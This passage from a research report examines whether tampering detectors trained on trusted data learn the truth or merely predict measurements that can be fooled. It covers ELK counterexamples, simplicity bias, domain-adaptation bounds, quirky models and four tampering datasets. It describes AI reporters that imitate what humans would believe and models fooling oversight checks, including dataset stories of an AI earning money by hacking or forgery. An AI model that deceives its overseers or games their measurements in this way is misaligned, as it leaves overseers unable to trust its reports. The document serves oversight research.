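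Penalising computation time could favour the translator, because it can reuse work that the predictor has already done, whereas the human simulator has to run a person's reasoning from the beginning to answer even one question. The counterexample is a training set whose questions need only easy reasoning. Simulating a person then takes a modest, fixed amount of computation, while the translator's search grows with the size of the net. The ARC researchers found this counterexample less discouraging than their earlier ones. They could not rule out a training set with problems hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

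The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes, so developers could penalise a reporter for depending on it. This penalty can fail if a robber first makes the camera show a safe diamond permanently, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera has been compromised, the predictor can already compute that viewers will see a diamond, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so therefore gets its answer earlier than an honest reporter.

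Two other proposals also have counterexamples. The first would penalise reporters that work with many different predictors, as the human simulator would because it needs only the variables for the actions and the video. But a bad reporter could check for the one predictor it was trained with and output nonsense for all others. The second would penalise answers that are inconsistent across inputs, but a reporter might find it easier to work out what would look consistent than to translate. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes later proposals that would reward a reporter for giving more varied answers. A bad reporter could respond by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video. If the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, this variant is too.

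These counterexamples show that each penalty can fail, not that it usually will. ARC was looking for a method that works in the worst case, but a developer might accept one that works most of the time.

In the tampering datasets, the combined measurement plays the role that the human simulator plays in ARC's scenario. Friedl and colleagues use the broader term "evaluation simulator", because the judge need not be a person. A few automated checks are much easier to simulate than a person's whole model of the world, so the wrong rule, predicting the measurement, takes less computation than in ARC's scenario. The right rule, reporting the truth, may also take less, since the detector covers only one question and a Python list with a diamond in it needs little translation into human concepts. Friedl and colleagues' proofs assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same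 variables, which sets aside the translation problem behind ARC's counterexample to the complexity penalty. Even with that assumption, they found no guarantee of honesty.

### Which features small networks prefer

In 2020, two groups directly tested the preference for easy rules by training networks on data in which several features fitted the labels. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained two standard image networks on data in which two of these features always predicted the label together. In each pair, one feature was much easier than the other to read from the trained network's activations. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The features ranked in the same order by how easily a linear classifier could read them from the networks before training.

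In their second experiment, they trained networks on inputs that contained an easy feature and a harder but more reliable one. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits. One half contained a feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained one that requires an XOR, which is true when exactly one of two values is true. The XOR feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but a five-layer network still relied on the easy feature when it matched only 80 per cent of the time. The researchers could reliably decode the XOR feature only from networks that used it. This suggests that a network trained from scratch can learn the easy rule without representing the hard feature in a usable form, though a pretrained language model may retain more of it.

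*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly with it. A linear feature needs one piece. In a "five-slab" feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces. The researchers trained networks on data with one linear feature and many five-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. Scrambling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect. This held even with 249 complex features and one simple one.

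The result was similar with images. Each image showed a handwritten zero above a car or a handwritten one above a truck. Four kinds of image network relied entirely on the digit, although one could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the photographs. In a further test, the simple feature was right only 95 per cent of the time, while seven-slab features were always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95 per cent of new examples right, whereas they reached 100 per cent when the data lacked that feature.

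This all-or-nothing behaviour matters for tampering detection because a detector that used the truth even partly, alongside the aggregate, could rank real positives above fake ones. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained did not mix rules. If fine-tuned language models behave similarly, a detector will work well when the truth is the easiest rule and be useless when the aggregate is easiest. Trusted-set fine-tuning depends on the same preference for simple features that Shah and colleagues present as a pitfall.

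The evidence comes mostly from artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier experiments used it because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They give one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

### Availability without simplicity

A network can also come to rely on a feature that is no simpler than the alternative. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how *predictive* a feature is, meaning how often it matches the label, from how *available* it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They embedded two linear features in inputs of 100 numbers. Neither feature took a more complicated rule to extract, but they multiplied one of them, the shortcut, by a larger factor. The other feature matched the label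 90 per cent of the time.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on that feature even when it was less predictive, for instance at 64 times the strength and 85 per cent predictivity. The bias grew with the network's depth, and linear models showed little of it. Hermann and colleagues then represented the two features in images as the colours of a circle and a square. An image network relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was less predictive.

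On a trusted set, the truth and the combined measurement both match the label 100 per cent of the time, so which one the model learns must depend on availability rather than predictivity. Availability may itself depend on the data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the true label rises, and in a trusted set the measurements correlate perfectly with the truth.

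### Pretrained models

Pretraining can reverse a preference. The networks that Hermann and Lampinen trained from scratch favoured colour over shape, but *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) found that pretrained models that take both images and text generalised by shape more than by colour after learning a category from examples in the prompt. When the examples were in text, the models leaned towards whichever feature the text mentioned first, even though word order has nothing to do with how hard either feature is to compute.

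Putting the trusted examples in a prompt might favour a different rule from the one fine-tuning on them would favour. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that language models often generalised more flexibly from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning on the same information. Roger and colleagues chose fine-tuning because they doubted that prompting would work in the hardest cases. Pretraining text contains plenty about what people *think* is true, but no correct answers that took more than human understanding to find. A prompted model would therefore probably answer as people would, much like ARC's human simulator.

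Research on emergent misalignment gives more direct evidence about fine-tuned language models. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as one with harmful answers, leads to bad behaviour on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the training data equally well but generalised better, and found no strong example. Both results suggest that which rule a model learns is largely determined before fine-tuning begins.

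An apparent repair can also come from an incidental feature of the training data. In experiments described in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length between the two kinds of training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow fine-tuning generalises so broadly. Theories of simplicity bias are not yet detailed enough to settle such questions. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* notes that the concept of simplicity bias helps to distinguish neural networks from other learning algorithms, but lists as an open problem what distinguishes two networks that differ only in their activation function, the formula applied at each unit.

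### Three meanings of "easier"

The experiments and arguments above use at least three different standards of what makes a rule easy:

| Meaning | What it measures | How it can differ from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler to describe | Length of the rule | "Run the program and look for a diamond" is short, but a program with a long loop takes many steps to run |
| Easier to compute | Steps needed for each answer | A memorised list of known tampering tricks is long, but looking something up in it is quick |
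| Learned first | How early in training the model gets it right | Amplifying a feature can make a network favour it without changing the rule's length or number of steps |

A language model that answers without writing out any reasoning has a fixed number of layers, so it can't learn a rule that takes more steps than those layers can perform, even if the rule is short to describe. ARC treated description length and computation as separate penalties for a similar reason, and each penalty has its own counterexample.

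Being learned first also doesn't guarantee a feature a lasting role. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks trained to report colour, texture and shape together. Both types of network tested learned colour fastest and shape slowest, but in one type, the ResNets, the internal representation strongly favoured shape. A rule that is learned late can also interfere. In the study of shortcuts and availability, models learned one shortcut in a set of bird photographs more slowly than the true label, and the availability measure could not detect that shortcut.

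The order of learning matters most when training stops early or the loss is already close to zero. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) explains that a language model's loss drops once it learns one easy feature, even if it hasn't learned deeper ones. The paper proposes repeating or rephrasing the training examples that lack easy features. In a trusted set, this could weaken the model's reliance on an incidental cue such as plain wording, but it could not do the same for the combined measurement, because no trusted example lacks it.

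For fine-tuning, the most useful standard is probably how available each rule is in the starting model. Hermann and Lampinen suggest examining a network before training to predict, with little compute, which features it will use. On a benchmark, researchers could train one probe for *y* and another for *A* on the starting model's activations and compare them. But the comparison needs correctly labelled fake positives, which a developer who needs the detector does not have.

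## How far the untrusted data may differ from the trusted data

The other condition for fine-tuning on trusted data to work is that the untrusted examples do not differ too much from the trusted ones. Roger and colleagues did not specify a limit, which depends on two separate effects of distribution shift.

A detector that has learned the right rule can still fail on harder inputs. For example, one that looks for a diamond in the list may fail to track the list's contents when the program is long. Rules that agreed on earlier inputs can also give different answers on new ones. If someone removes the diamond and fools all three checks, the aggregate of the checks will wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there.

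Either effect can occur without the other. If each untrusted program used only simple actions from the trusted set, fifty in a row, the programs would be hard to follow but contain no fake positives. If a developer instead added every kind of elaborate program except the fakes to the trusted set, the model would get practice with all the actions, but nothing in its training would distinguish the truth from the aggregate.

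The second effect is always present when there is tampering, because the untrusted set then contains fake positives and the trusted set, by definition, has none.

The two effects also damage a detector in different ways. Of 1,000 untrusted diamond programs in the same proportions as the training data, 400 would be real positives, 100 would be fake positives and 500 would have at least one negative measurement, in which case we can assume the diamond is gone. Suppose one detector looks for the diamond but misreads the code in a fifth of each group, while another predicts the aggregate perfectly.

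| Detector | Wrong about the diamond | Real vs Fake AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Right rule, misreads a fifth of programs | 200 of 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Aggregate, never misreads | 100 of 1,000 | 0.5 |

The second detector makes half as many mistakes, but they are all on fake positives, so it is useless for finding tampering. This matters for the theory of distribution shift, which mostly deals with error rates.

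### A bound on the error after a shift

The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They asked when a classifier trained on one kind of data will do well on another, as when a spam filter trained on some people's email has to work for a new user. With the trusted set as the training data and the untrusted set as the new data, their bound on the error of a rule *h* is

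untrusted error of *h* ≤ trusted error of *h* + ½*d* + λ.

- The **trusted error** is the share of trusted inputs on which *h* is wrong.
- The **divergence**, *d*, measures how differently rules can disagree on the two sets. For any two rules the model could learn, take the share of untrusted inputs on which they disagree and the share of trusted inputs on which they disagree. Half of *d* is the largest difference between these shares for any pair of rules.
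- **λ** is the lowest total error, trusted plus untrusted, that any single rule can achieve. If no rule does well on both sets, λ is large and the bound promises little.

A further term, left out here, covers the sampling error when developers estimate *d* from a limited number of examples.

The proof takes three steps. Let *h*\* be the rule with the lowest total error.

1. If *h* is wrong on an untrusted input, then either *h*\* is wrong there too or the two rules disagree. The untrusted error of *h* is therefore at most the untrusted error of *h*\* plus the share of untrusted inputs on which they disagree.
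2. That share is at most ½*d* greater than the share of trusted inputs on which they disagree.
3. Two rules can disagree on a trusted input only if one of them is wrong, so the trusted share is at most the sum of their trusted errors.

Adding these up gives the trusted error of *h*, plus ½*d*, plus the two errors of *h*\*, which together make λ.

### What the bound permits

Suppose the model could learn either the truth *y* or the aggregate *A*, and the two disagree on 10 per cent of untrusted inputs, as in the diamond data. They never disagree on trusted inputs, so the shares differ by 0.1 and ½*d* is at least 0.1. Both rules have a trusted error of 0, and λ is 0 because the truth is also right on every untrusted input. If no other pair of rules has a larger difference, the bound is 0 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 for both rules.

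| Rule learned | Trusted error | Bound on untrusted error | Actual untrusted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (*y*) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Aggregate (*A*) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A model that learned the aggregate has exactly the largest error that the bound allows, so a model can satisfy the bound and still have learned the wrong rule. The bound also can't show which rule the model learned, because it has the same value for every rule with the same trusted error.

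Adding other candidate rules can only loosen the bound. In the earlier example of eight stories about money, the rule "plain wording means success" disagreed with the truth on three of the four untrusted stories. If the model could learn that rule too, ½*d* would be at least 0.75.

A small divergence doesn't ensure that a model can tell real inputs from fakes. If only 1 per cent of the untrusted inputs were fake, the bound could be as low as 0.01. A model that learned the aggregate would satisfy that bound and still have a Real vs Fake AUROC of 0.5.

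Developers can estimate the divergence without any labels, roughly by training a classifier to tell trusted inputs from untrusted ones. But a language model could probably separate the diamond programs almost perfectly by detecting elaborate actions. Half the divergence would then be close to 1, so the bound would allow almost any error rate. Harmless differences, such as new variable names, would also raise the estimate as much as harmful ones.

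*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that no learner can use the unlabelled untrusted inputs to find the right rule in every case. This holds even when the correct labelling rule is the same across both sets and some learnable rule has almost no error on either, as in the example above. For many classes of rules, every learner faces some labelling on which it has at least an even chance of getting half or more of the new inputs wrong.

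Their proof constructs two labellings that agree on the training data and give opposite answers on the new data. For tampering, the two labellings could be *y* and *A*. The learner gets the same trusted labels and the same untrusted inputs whichever labelling the developer intends. On the fake positives, any yes-or-no answer is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so the learner's error rates under the two labellings add up to 1.

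The guarantee would hold again if we assumed that the divergence is small. But when both *y* and *A* are learnable, the divergence can be small only if fake positives are rare. The guarantee then holds because there are few fakes to misclassify, whether or not the model can detect tampering. If a modest shift helps the model detect fakes, it must do so by affecting which rule the model learns or how well it applies that rule.

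### Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

Several studies have tested how well models handle harder inputs, and their results seem to conflict. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave language models easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics, and included general-knowledge trivia. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps.

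Their main result is the "supervision gap recovered":

(accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) ÷ (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training)

If a model gets 50 per cent of hard questions right without training, 60 per cent after training on hard questions and 58 per cent after training on easy ones, the easy questions have recovered 80 per cent of the gain from training on hard ones. With eight or ten easy examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70B recovered between 70 and 100 per cent of this gain on all four datasets. Light fine-tuning on 160 examples gave similar figures on three of them.

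The benefit shrank when the training questions were much easier than the test. On college-level questions, the model recovered 74 per cent of the gap when trained on eighth-grade examples and 57 per cent when trained on third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues also found that easy data could work better than hard data when the hard data had more labelling errors, for instance when 20 per cent of the hard labels and 10 per cent of the easy ones were wrong. Those errors were random, whereas tampered labels are wrong in a pattern that a model can learn.

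A tampering detector only has to judge an outcome, which may be easier than producing one. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared models that write solutions (generators) with models that score them (evaluators). The researchers trained both on levels 1 to 3 of a five-level set of competition mathematics problems. Using the evaluator's scores to weight a vote among many sampled solutions worked better than a simple majority vote, especially on harder problems. The researchers concluded that evaluators transfer from easy to hard problems better than generators do.

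They found a similar result for code. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on introductory problems solved 3.3 per cent of interview-level problems when it sampled one program per problem. When an evaluator, also trained only on introductory problems, chose the best of 16 programs, the model solved 10.7 per cent.

Using the evaluator to train a generator helped less. In the best reinforcement learning run of a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 44.1 to 53.8 per cent on easy mathematics problems, but only from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent on hard ones. The test had about 260 hard problems, so the gain on them was about three problems.

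A later result also favours evaluators. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a small network uses a weak model's activations to estimate which of that model's answers to trust. The researchers trained the network on the same kind of competition problems and applied it to a harder contest, the AIME, where one of the weak models got fewer than 5 per cent of the answers right. A student model trained on the answers the network selected did almost as well as one trained on the correct answers.

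### Why the studies disagree

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They collected answers from more than 4,000 language models to the questions in each of six datasets and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that assigns each question a difficulty β and each model an ability θ. The chance of a correct answer is then 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)), so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly.

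The researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty and fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time. The models improved mostly on groups of similar difficulty. On much easier or harder groups, they sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning. On a broad test of academic knowledge, for example, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth did well on the neighbouring groups, but its performance dropped quickly on the harder half.

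The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of difficulty ratings | Mostly human measures | Answers of thousands of language models |
| Levels of difficulty | Two or three | Ten |
| Main model | Pretrained only | Already trained to follow instructions |
| Training | Prompts, probes or light fine-tuning | Fine-tuning of all weights |
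| Comparison | No training, and training on hard data | No training |

Kordi and colleagues point to the first two. Human ratings of difficulty were only weakly related to the models' results, and on some datasets the relation was negative. An "easy" set chosen by school grade therefore contains many questions that are hard for a model, and the "hard" test set contains many that are easy for it. Having only two or three difficulty levels makes the difference between the training and test sets even smaller.

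The choice of comparison probably matters as well. If training on hard questions improves a model only slightly, training on easy ones can produce the same improvement and still help very little. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Hase and colleagues found that easy examples in the prompt worked as well as hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues found almost no improvement from training on any group. These results are compatible, and the studies also agree that transfer weakens as the difference in difficulty grows.

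People choose trusted examples that they can understand. If human and model difficulty are as weakly related elsewhere as in these datasets, a trusted set that looks easy to people may still include examples the model finds hard. This is less likely for the diamond programs, where the elaborate actions are probably harder for both people and models.

Developers can test for this first effect using only trusted data, by training a detector on the easier half of the trusted set and testing it on the harder half. If accuracy falls sharply on the harder half, it will probably fall further on the untrusted set. Good accuracy is weaker evidence that the detector will work on the untrusted set, because those examples may be harder still.

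Neither this test nor the studies above can show whether a detector learned the wrong rule. The labels in the studies contain no tampering, and nobody designed the hard questions to separate the correct answer from a misleading measurement. In the coding experiment, a program counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests, so an evaluator that predicted test results instead of correctness would have scored just as well.

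### Probes on models that give false answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested both effects together. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each one learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so the model learns to label "23 + 14 = 47" as "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob.

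The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' activations, using only prompts with Alice and the easiest quarter of the questions. On these prompts, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to read either one, just as a detector trained on a trusted set could learn either *y* or *A*. The main test used prompts with Bob and the hardest quarter of the questions, where the two answers often differ.

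The best probes mostly tracked the correct answer, with an average AUROC of 0.79 on this test. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers got 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts got 0.87. The best method recovered 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89 per cent when the researchers changed only the name and used questions of all difficulties, so most of the loss in the main test seems to come from difficulty. Results also varied widely by topic. In the main test, the same method recovered 92 per cent of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40 per cent on science questions.

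This method reads the activations twice, once with each possible answer added to the prompt, and fits one classifier to both sets. The choice of layer also matters, since probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to output.

Accuracy on Alice's easy questions did not reliably show which of these a probe had learned. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer whose probe, on the training distribution, has an AUROC at least 95 per cent as far above 0.5 as that of the best layer's probe. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, so developers could try it for a tampering detector.

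The experiment is still easier than tampering detection in some respects. Fine-tuning taught the models the correct answers to hard questions in Alice's prompts. As Mallen and colleagues point out, the models in the Redwood datasets were not taught the ground truth in this way. The models in the experiment could also use a name in the prompt to tell when to answer falsely, which may have encouraged them to compute the truth first and then alter it. A model that predicts measurements might use one mechanism throughout, and it would look truthful on the trusted examples only because the measurements there match the truth. The researchers describe that possibility but did not test it.

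Most of the models also changed little in fine-tuning, because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. In a comparison without the largest model, the best method recovered 76 per cent of the gap after this training and 69 per cent after full fine-tuning.

Later work builds on these experiments. *MechELK* (2026) uses quirky models as one of three benchmarks for finding knowledge that a model does not express. Instead of using an external probe, *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report such knowledge. Probes in general still have trouble transferring between datasets. One remedy, described in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025), is to train a probe on many tasks and domains at once. This gave decent results on new tasks, but it requires collecting a lot of data, and a trusted set may not be that varied.

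### Shifts designed to expose the wrong rule

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Generalization Analogies*. They fine-tuned reward models, which score responses, to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested them across 69 distribution shifts of two types. "Extreme" shifts greatly change the subject, difficulty or format. "Probing" shifts test whether the model has learned a particular wrong rule.

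The reward models did well on many of the extreme shifts. A model based on LLaMA-30B chose the better response to 84 per cent of US history questions when trained on Python programming instructions, and reached 75 per cent on much harder visual puzzles when trained on easy ones.

The reward models did much worse on the probing shifts. In one test, an instruction forbids a certain kind of answer but mentions that giving it would earn $100, and the models often preferred the forbidden answer. When an instruction asked for a wrong answer, they tended to prefer the right one. Both choices resemble what people usually write. In ordinary training examples, plausible human text mostly follows the instruction too, so the models may have learned to recognise that kind of text instead of obedience to the instruction.

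Lack of ability does not explain these failures. The researchers also trained models on up to 650 examples of each new type, sometimes in a version without misleading cues, and most of the models then got nearly everything right. A model's performance after this training had almost no correlation with its performance without it. A small change to an instruction can therefore reveal that a model learned the wrong rule, even though a much more visible shift may do no harm.

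Across all the shifts, the fine-tuned LLaMA-30B model was right on 66 per cent of examples, but it agreed on 70 per cent with a crude rule that picks whichever response the original language model assigns a higher probability. It's not clear that the fine-tuned model used probability itself as a cue. The rule's accuracy on the training data only weakly predicted how far the rule's mistakes overlapped with the model's. Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in pretraining text may be easier for fine-tuning to pick up, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

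The researchers then collected 15 difficult shifts of both types into a benchmark called GENIES. They scored each training method by

(*S* − *Z*) / *T*,

where *S* is the accuracy on the new data after training on the original data, *Z* is the accuracy of the probability rule and *T* is the accuracy after training on the new type of data. Matching *T* on every shift would give an average of 48 per cent. Light fine-tuning scored 4 per cent. The best method, which reads the model's internal representations along a single direction, scored 12 per cent, and was close to chance or worse on six of the 15 shifts. These figures are not typical of distribution shifts, because the researchers chose the 15 partly for the failure of standard fine-tuning on them.

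Accuracy on data like the training data was again a poor guide to how well a method transferred. Light fine-tuning reached 94 per cent on such data, while the method that transferred best reached 86 per cent.

The quirky-model probes may have done better because the correct and wrong answers were easier to separate in their task. Fine-tuning had given those models a distinct representation of the correct answer, and they gave wrong answers only when a particular name appeared. In the reward-model experiments, the wrong rule was a general preference that fitted both the pretraining text and most of the training labels. A tampering detector could resemble either case, depending on how strongly the starting model represents the truth and how readily it predicts the measurements.

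Larger models may not solve the problem by themselves. Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, the reward models improved on the extreme shifts but, on average, not on the probing ones. Small models did help predict how a larger one would generalise, as the accuracies of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B had a correlation of 0.90 across the 69 shifts. Developers could use a small model to compare training methods on artificial shifts where they know the correct answers. These models were all within about a factor of ten in size, so small models may not predict how much larger ones generalise.

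## Results on four tampering datasets

In 2023, Roger and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test of the two conditions. They built four datasets, trained detectors on only the trusted part of each, and compared them with models trained on the untrusted labels or on the ground truth. The detectors mostly did badly. But the researchers wanted hard cases, and one of their aims was to make the trusted examples different enough from the untrusted ones that a method would need the untrusted data to succeed. They therefore deliberately made the first condition, a modest distribution shift, hard to meet.

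The researchers did not measure either condition independently. They gave no figure for the distance between the trusted and untrusted sets, and they didn't test which rule the starting model could compute more easily. We can therefore only judge whether the conditions predicted a result by looking at how the researchers built the dataset.

### The four tasks

**Diamond in a vault.** The researchers wrote 29 simple action templates and 76 elaborate ones by hand, and a script filled in the details to produce thousands of different actions. Each program has one to four protector actions and three to five robber actions. Some actions sit inside an `if` statement, and some are commented out and never run. The vault's code comes in four versions that accept the same commands but behave differently. Trusted programs use only the simple templates. The researchers made eight versions of the dataset,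 each leaving out a random quarter of the elaborate templates, to see how much a result depended on the particular tricks in the data.

**Generated stories.** Each story describes an AI system's plan for earning a set sum and stops before anyone carries it out. GPT-4 wrote the stories and labeled them, because real outcomes would have been too expensive to obtain. For each of the auditor's three checks, GPT-4 predicted whether the sum would appear and whether anything would look suspicious. The measurement is positive only if the sum appears and nothing looks suspicious. The ground truth is GPT-4's answer to whether the account would really contain the money.

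The trusted stories come from a smaller range of prompts and use simple English. In the untrusted stories, the AI often earns money by hacking, identity theft or forgery, so a real success can sound a lot like tampering.

In the **text properties** dataset, the model receives a passage of web text and a numbered list of editing instructions, each of the form "if the text has this property, add that". The last instruction is always to add expressions of joy, several confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film if its condition is met. GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5 carries out the instructions. The measurements are GPT-4's answers to whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference. The ground truth is whether the original text met the last instruction's condition.

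In one fake positive, the text comes from a patent for an engine part and fails the last condition, which is that it contains an example. But its technical tone, scientific language and niche topic trigger three earlier instructions to add happy anticipation, a discussion of prediction markets and a reference to an action film, so all three measurements come out positive. Trusted examples never include such look-alike edits. The trusted and untrusted examples also use different conditions, all drawn from a pool of 50.

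The **function correctness** dataset pairs each programming problem with a Python function and its tests. Some functions are solutions, and others are AI-written attempts designed to fail on some kinds of input. Most of the problems are also AI-written and fairly easy. With only the problems from two existing collections, even a 16-billion-weight model struggled to predict the test results.

| | Diamond in a vault | Generated stories | Text properties | Function correctness |
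|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Is a diamond in the list? | Is the money in the account? | Does the text meet the last condition? | Is the function correct? |
| Measurements | 3 checks of the vault | 3 checks by an auditor | 3 features of the edited text | 5 to 10 tests |
| Trusted examples | Simple actions | Narrow prompts, simple English | Other conditions, no look-alike edits | At most four lines |
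| Training examples | 25,000 per version | 3,825 | 5,313 | 113,560 |
| Trusted share | 20% | 11% | 25% | 10% |
| Fake positives in training data | 8% | 13% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Fake positives in validation data | 40% | 13% | 21% | 40% |
| Model (weights) | CodeGen (350 million) | Pythia (1.4 billion) | MPT (7 billion) | CodeGen (2 billion) |
| AUROC for single measurements | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
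| AUROC for the aggregate | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The shares of fake positives are out of all training examples, including trusted ones. The AUROCs in the last two rows measure how well the measurement predictor separates positive from negative results on untrusted validation data, not how well a tampering detector separates real from fake positives. The researchers chose the smallest pretrained model that could predict the measurements accurately, but predictions were poor on the last two datasets even with larger models.

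The labels on these two rows may be swapped, either in the main table or in the appendices. In the appendices, Roger and colleagues report 0.93 for single measurements and 0.96 for the aggregate on the diamonds dataset, and 0.82 and 0.73 on the functions dataset. Both pairs are closer to the main table's figures if its two rows are swapped.

### What the trusted-set methods had to beat

Two of the simple baselines, trusted-only fine-tuning and retraining a probe on the frozen measurement predictor, use only trusted labels in their final step. A third is the measurement predictor itself, which was trained on the untrusted labels, including the fake ones.

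To estimate the best achievable score, the researchers also trained two models on ground truth labels for untrusted examples, which no developer would have in practice. One is a linear probe on the frozen measurement predictor. The other is a fine-tuned version of the whole model, which gives a looser limit because training could teach the model things it didn't represent before.

Trusted-set probe retraining and the ground truth probe both fit a linear probe to the same activations from the same frozen model. If the ground truth probe does well and trusted-set probe retraining does badly, the truth was linearly decodable from the activations, but training on the trusted labels did not find it.

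### Diamonds

On the diamond programs, four more elaborate methods that also use the untrusted data beat all the simple baselines. One of the four is a probe trained to recognise inconsistent measurements. The weakest averaged a Real vs Fake AUROC of about 0.89, so trusted-only fine-tuning and probe retraining must both have averaged less.

The paper is inconsistent about how close the best methods came to the ground truth probe. Roger and colleagues write in the results section that none of the four came close, but in the summary table they write that all four "come close to matching" it, and in the discussion that the best methods almost match it. The inconsistency may be partly about what counts as close. The best method scored about 0.93 in one of their analyses, so it ranked about 7 pairs in 100 wrongly. If the ground truth probe scored 0.99, the gap would be only 0.06, but the method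 would make seven times as many mistakes as the probe.

The ceiling also depended on the training settings. The ground truth probe did better at 16 times the usual learning rate, even though its loss was no lower. So even when the training data included correctly labelled fakes, the loss did not reliably indicate how well a probe separated fakes from real successes.

In principle, the diamond dataset meets the second condition, because the combined measurement is the truth plus some tampering. It doesn't clearly meet the first. If the script picked templates with equal probability, then before the researchers rebalanced the data, about two thirds of the actions in an untrusted program would have been elaborate ones, and only about 1 per cent of the shortest programs would have contained none. A detector trained on the trusted set gets no labelled examples of these elaborate actions. Together,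 the two conditions would predict a result between success and failure. An average below 0.89 is consistent with that, but the bound is too loose to confirm it.

Four further checks give a better idea of what was going on.

The first is that training on the untrusted data before fine-tuning on the trusted examples gave a small advantage. If the tampered labels had taught the model a rule that the trusted data couldn't remove, we would expect a disadvantage instead. Practice on the elaborate code probably helped slightly more than the false labels hurt.

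In the second check, the researchers tested detectors on programs containing the elaborate templates they had left out of training. Scores stayed about the same, even on programs that used only the left-out templates. This suggests that methods that train on untrusted data don't just memorise a list of tricks. The result is less informative about trusted-only fine-tuning, because that detector never trains on any elaborate templates.

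The third check fits less well with the usual explanation of why the truth should be easy to compute. Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols, along with common words from the templates, with single letters from a randomly chosen dictionary. They also removed the fixed opening section of each program. These changes would make the programs nearly unreadable to a programmer, but the predictor's AUROC for the aggregate fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, and the detectors' scores stayed quite similar. The researchers took this as a hint that the models mostly find patterns in the data that have little to do with their pretrained knowledge of code.

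If so, the argument that a model must track the vault's contents to predict the checks is doubtful for this dataset. The model may have learned statistical signs that a diamond survives, such as which actions tend to occur together. Those signs could still make the truth easier to learn than the combined measurement, but they aren't guaranteed to, and they would be specific to these templates.

As a last check, the researchers repeated the experiment with three weaker Pythia models of 70 to 410 million weights, which had seen little code. The smallest predicted the aggregate with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.96 for CodeGen. The ground truth probe got much worse, every detection method got worse with it, and the results varied widely depending on which templates the dataset left out. This suggests that the model must be able to work out the truth before either condition can hold, since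 a rule can't be the easiest one to learn if the model can't represent it.

### Stories

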